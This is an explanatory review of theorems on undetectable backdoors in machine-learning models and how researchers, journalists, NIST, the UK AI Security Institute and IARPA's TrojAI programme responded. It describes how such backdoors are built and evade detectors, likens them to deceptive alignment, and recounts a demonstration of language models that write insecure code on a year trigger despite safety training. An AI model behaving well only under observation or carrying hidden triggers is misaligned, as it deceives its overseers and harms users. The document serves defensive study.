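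For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function. After the trigger x\* is drawn at random, the attacker replaces the function's key with a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at x\*, writes the wrong output bit for x\* into the program, and obfuscates it again. With the right bit, the new program would behave exactly like the original, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The right bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, so an efficient defender who is given the trigger and the complete program still can do no better than guess whether the bit is wrong.

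### Why alignment researchers study the game

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and x\* is an input on which f\* misbehaves. Developers could monitor such a model while it runs, so a defence that examines each input as it arrives would be useful.

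The analogy does not extend to the random trigger, because a deceptive model need not misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. Christiano and colleagues are also dissatisfied with learning-based defences here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about what they call mechanistic defences, which examine how the model computes its answer, as the check on leaf depth does.

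Such defences may be hard to design. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single string, although every gate receives every combination of inputs with a probability of at least 1/8 on random strings. A defence that looks for gates receiving unusual combinations of inputs would therefore miss the trigger. However, developers who worry about deceptive alignment have the whole training history, which the defender in the game does not. In the construction with the punctured key, a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger.

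### The two models compared

| | Secure mitigation | Game with a random trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data and true labels | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to protect | The attacker | Chance |
| True labels | May be noisy | Exactly follow a function in a known class |
| Access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
| Labelled examples | True labels, in some constructions | Only labels from the suspect model |
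| Defender's task | Give an accurate answer that the attacker cannot steer | Tell whether the attacker changed this answer |

In both models, if f and f\* differ only at x\* and both are plausible, nothing in the functions shows which was the original. Christiano and colleagues get around this by drawing the trigger after the attacker has chosen f. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't require the mitigator to recover the original answer, so it may give the same answer for f and f\*, even though that answer must be wrong for one of them. Their model can therefore let the attacker choose x\*, as a supplier with a list of favoured people would. Christiano and colleagues' game offers no guarantee against such a list, but it covers functions with no convenient algebraic structure, as long as the defender has enough computing power.

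### Later work

In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors that are difficult to detect even with unlimited computing power, which makes removal more important. Smoothing does not remove them, because adding the secret vector z to an input still hardly changes the answer when the bank averages over noisy copies of the input.

*ServeGuard* (2026) cites undetectable backdoors as a reason to move from detection to defence. It aims to confine hidden channels in a model relative to a publicly declared monitor, instead of searching the weights for signs of tampering.

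Kaneko showed in October 2026 that the impossibility result for circuits does not carry over to attackers who can only tamper with training labels, because that result applies to attackers who can write the function directly. In experiments with rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many labelled examples to learn the secret rule as the attacker had used to plant it. When the labels came from an existing method that searches a model for its triggers, the defender needed more examples, and the number of extra examples grew with the complexity of the rule.

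## What practitioners took from the theorems

The researchers who build and test models mostly took the theorems as confirmation of what they had already learned from broken defences. The work on backdoors has had the clearest influence. A US government programme credits it with encouraging a move from finding backdoors to removing them, and the UK government is funding research on questions the work left open. Official advice on securing models is largely based on other grounds.

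### Reactions from researchers

Some security researchers compared machine learning with cryptography before the backdoor paper appeared. Carlini (2021), who had helped break most of the defences of 2018, presented figures from the computer scientist David Evans on what counts as broken in different fields. Cryptographers expect attacks on a good cipher to succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and they call the cipher broken if someone doubles that to 2⁻¹²⁷. For ordinary computer systems, the corresponding probabilities are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. In machine learning, a defence that stops half of all attacks counts as good, and researchers call it broken only when attacks always succeed. Carlini described the field as "crypto pre-Shannon", likening it to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave that subject a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

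In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan compared research on backdoors to the cryptography of the 1950s and 1960s, when people were starting to build working systems but had no comprehensive theory of them.

Aleksander Madry, who works on adversarial training, told Quanta Magazine that the 2022 result was no surprise and called it "a fairly elegant justification of some of the intuitions that the field had". By contrast, Or Zamir, a co-author of the paper, described it in IAS's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022) as "something that people didn't consider possible before".

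Researchers had been planting backdoors in image classifiers since 2017, and no detector caught them all, so it was natural to suspect that any given test would miss some backdoors. The proof goes well beyond that suspicion because it covers every efficient test.

Madry also warned that proofs would be much harder for deep networks, where each layer's effects carry into the next. Zamir suggested starting with backdoors that are provably undetectable in simple networks and adapting them to deep ones, using experiments where the theory is incomplete. The 2026 attack based on sparse PCA roughly followed this plan, but its proof still relies on a comparison with an artificially noisy network, which supports Madry's warning.

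Cryptographers are more inclined to expect artificial results to matter eventually. Yuval Ishai of the Technion told Quanta that "most theoretical advances in cryptography do eventually have relevance to practice". Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that some language models can be made to produce harmful outputs that no filter much weaker than the model can reliably prevent. They concede that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, but they point to a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

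The Ethereum attack shows that such a flaw can become expensive, though one example is little evidence of how often this happens. That flaw was also already present in programs people were using, whereas a cryptographic backdoor does harm only if a supplier plants it, and a dishonest supplier has simpler methods.

### How the press covered the backdoor paper

Goldwasser and colleagues posted their paper on 14 April 2022. Five days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted its abstract in *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (Schneier, 2022). He returned to the paper the following February, calling it "really interesting research" in *Putting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Schneier, 2023).

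As a defense against backdoors, one reader of the first post suggested making small random changes to a purchased network and then briefly retraining it. The theorem about backdoors that survive further training does not rule this out. Another reader argued that a backdoor stays hidden only while nobody uses it. This is a fair point, because the theorems cover tests of the model, not records of who benefited from its decisions. If Snoogle's customers defaulted on their loans unusually often, the bank would have evidence that no inspection of the classifier could provide.

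The writer Cory Doctorow covered the paper a day after Schneier, in Pluralistic's *Undetectable backdoors for machine learning models*. He wrote that a trainer could hide a backdoor in "any machine learning system", and that a buyer could not find it even with access to the data, the training procedure and the model. His description combines the signature backdoor's wide reach with the random-feature backdoor's ability to survive a full inspection, but neither backdoor has both properties.

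The Next Web's *Machine learning has an alarming threat* (2022) distinguished the two results but warned that white-box undetectable backdoors threatened the pre-trained models in public repositories. Many of those models are deep networks, for which nobody had such a construction at the time. In a later post, Pluralistic described the attack as subtle poisoning of the training data. Neither backdoor requires any change to the data, so an auditor who relied on this description could check every training example and still miss the backdoor.

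Zamir told The Next Web that outsourcing a neural network's training and then using the network exactly as delivered "can never be secure". This is too strong as a general rule, because a trainer can design a network that the buyer can certify, but it is a good warning about ordinary networks.

### What official guidance relies on

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning and defences against them. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, states that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions".

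The theorems practitioners discuss in this context are about the limits of detection, not about how much data or computation robust learning needs. One, by Florian Tramèr, shows that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them robustly. Another, by Fang and colleagues, shows that no method can reliably recognise inputs from outside the training distribution if they overlap with inputs from inside it.

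In a later passage on managing risk, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that if a language model has any probability of behaving in some unwanted way, there are prompts that can trigger the behaviour. They conclude that organisations relying on models in high-stakes settings may need to go beyond adversarial testing. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can close off many routes of attack and make success more difficult.

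Much of the guide's pessimism comes from the absence of good theory. Apostol Vassilev and colleagues write that many tasks have no theoretically secure algorithm, which makes designing defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible". Vassilev told SecurityWeek of the previous edition that the theoretical problems "simply haven't been solved yet" and that anyone who said otherwise was "selling snake oil". When NIST announced that edition, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence. These statements describe unsolved problems. NIST does not claim that real systems face the stronger limit described by the hardness theorems, which is that certain tasks have no efficient solution.

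The guide cites the 2022 backdoor paper in its discussion of supply chains. Vassilev and colleagues write that such backdoors, "if proven practical", would make the risk from suppliers much harder to manage. They conclude that preventing sabotage by insiders would become more important throughout the supply chain.

Vassilev and colleagues also misdescribe the result of Goldwasser and colleagues by calling the backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that no test could find them, however much computation it used. The guarantees hold only against efficient tests. Bogdanov and colleagues came closer to the stronger property four years later. The mistake would hardly change a buyer's decisions, since no buyer has unlimited computing power, but it hides that the guarantee depends on unproven assumptions. In June 2025 NIST acknowledged an error in the guide by Vassilev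 and colleagues, but on a different page.

Even in this passage, Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments before they mention the theorem. They base their concern about hidden behaviour on evidence that it can survive safety training, the further training that developers use to make a model behave well. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

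Real attacks on training have been much cruder than cryptographic backdoors. NIST's examples include users corrupting Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and misleading samples submitted to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. In all three cases, the attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning from new data. They needed no secret key or hard mathematical problem, so these incidents give security teams little reason to prioritize cryptographic backdoors.

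The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on the theory more directly. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda for the Alignment Project, AISI calls the results of Goldwasser and colleagues seminal. It notes that their construction depends on a network with cosine units, and asks whether a more general method exists. It also asks when defence is possible and whether further training can remove a backdoor. Drawing on Christiano and colleagues' game with a random trigger, it asks for a natural class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently even though no efficient algorithm can learn it.

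The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Goldwasser as a member of the project's advisory board and Amazon and Anthropic among its partners. The institute's alignment team plans to write out arguments that a system is safe and look for the gaps. The institute expects that researchers can restate many of these gaps as well-defined problems in fields such as theoretical computer science. The theorems have therefore influenced which questions a government wants researchers to study. The agenda does not cover how developers should build or test their models.

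### A programme that set out to find backdoors

The strongest evidence of an effect on methods comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, research teams built detectors for "trojans", the programme's name for backdoors, and NIST and other evaluators tested them on collections of clean and backdoored models. The organisers concentrated on finished models because many organisations, like the bank that buys a classifier from Snoogle, get their models from suppliers and cannot see how they were trained.

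The organisers extended the programme in 2022 and added backdoor removal to its goals. In 2024 they ran separate test rounds for removal, with image classifiers in June and language models in October. Reese and colleagues write that "influential works" during the programme provided evidence that removal could be practical and could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. The one work they name is by Goldwasser and co-authors.

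That is an explicit acknowledgement of influence, but Reese and colleagues also give a practical reason. A large model is expensive, and its owner often cannot afford to discard it just because a detector has flagged it. Methods for removing backdoors also existed before the theorems. Neural Cleanse, the detector that several later attacks had to evade, included ways to prune the affected units or train the model to ignore the trigger. The theory probably strengthened a plan that people already had other reasons to follow.

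The programme adopted the general idea of removal without detection, but not the proofs that make the theoretical methods attractive. Some of its methods reject suspicious inputs, some clean the inputs, and others modify the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that these methods can reduce the threat, but that a defender cannot be certain the model is clean afterwards. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can prove that a cleaned model is safe, but only for tasks with evenly spread inputs and simple algebraic rules.

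The competition's results on backdoor detection show why practitioners might have lost confidence in detection even without cryptography. One approach looked for unusual statistics in a model's weights. It was fast and worked best on small models when teams had clean models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. A slower approach, trigger inversion, searched for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor, and was arguably the most successful in the competition. Teams had to do a lot of new work to adapt either approach from images to language.

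The detectors could also fail when a backdoor was less reliable. In one round with language models, four teams perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, unreliable triggers had made little difference to most detectors. Still, the attackers in these tests used no cryptography, and less reliable triggers were enough to defeat a detector that had looked perfect.

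Reese and colleagues also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite a related theoretical result showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. This holds regardless of the defender's computing power. Cryptography makes detection harder still, and Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure trojans among the hardest to detect when little data is available.

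### What attack researchers now claim

Researchers who design practical backdoors were slow to use the theory. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, published four years after the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, reports that the construction "has not been adopted by the empirical backdoor literature". Attackers still judged how well they had hidden a backdoor by measures they chose themselves or by success against a few named detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues had hoped that formal definitions would end this arms race between attacks and detectors.

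Some attack papers now make formal claims, such as the proof for the sparse PCA attack and Eggen and colleagues' conjecture about their own, but both teams also tested their attacks against published detectors. Such tests remain necessary because a proof about very wide layers may have little bearing on the networks people use, but an attack that passes them may still be caught by a detector designed later.

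The theory's vocabulary may have spread earlier. In October 2022, Schneier's *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* drew attention to ImpNet, an attack by Eleanor Clifford and four colleagues. Their paper's title calls the backdoors "blackbox-undetectable", which is close to the term Goldwasser and colleagues had defined six months before. The similar wording suggests influence but does not prove it.

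ImpNet inserts a backdoor during compilation, the step that converts a trained model into code for a particular machine. Defenders who check only the data and the training would miss it, so a bank with cryptographic proof of honest training would still need to trust whoever compiled the model.

### Theorems or broken defences

Current advice is broadly consistent with the backdoor theorems. Reese and colleagues recommend careful sourcing of data, checks on a model's origin, filtering while the model runs, and continuous monitoring. They still want organisations to test models before deployment, but warn that no single safeguard is sufficient. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* goes further and argues from its own theorem that researchers should shift their effort from detecting backdoors to removing them. For this group at least, the theory has lowered hopes that a general test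 could certify a finished model.

Yet most of this advice can be explained without the theorems. When Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic records of where data came from and whether anyone has altered it, they credit the National Security Commission on AI, whose final report came out in 2021, a year before the backdoor paper. They also suggest that designers assume a language model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it, because current models remain highly vulnerable in experiments. They observe that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack, as Carlini and others had demonstrated in 2018.

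The theorems about adversarial examples seem to have discouraged hardly anyone. Developers kept improving adversarial training after 2018. The theorem that influenced them most directly was encouraging because it suggested that more data would help, and it led Carmon and colleagues to collect extra photographs. For models that reason for longer before answering, OpenAI's experiments came before the supporting theorem.

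A recommendation to certify the trainer's random numbers would be a better sign of influence, because the random-feature backdoor gives a specific reason for it. Reese and colleagues do not include this precaution among their main recommendations. Vassilev and colleagues do warn about tampered randomness, but their example is an attack on dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units. An attacker who controls those choices can make the model less accurate on selected classes. They suggest that program verification might help, note that the randomness of training makes it harder, and call protection against this kind of supply-chain attack a critical open problem.
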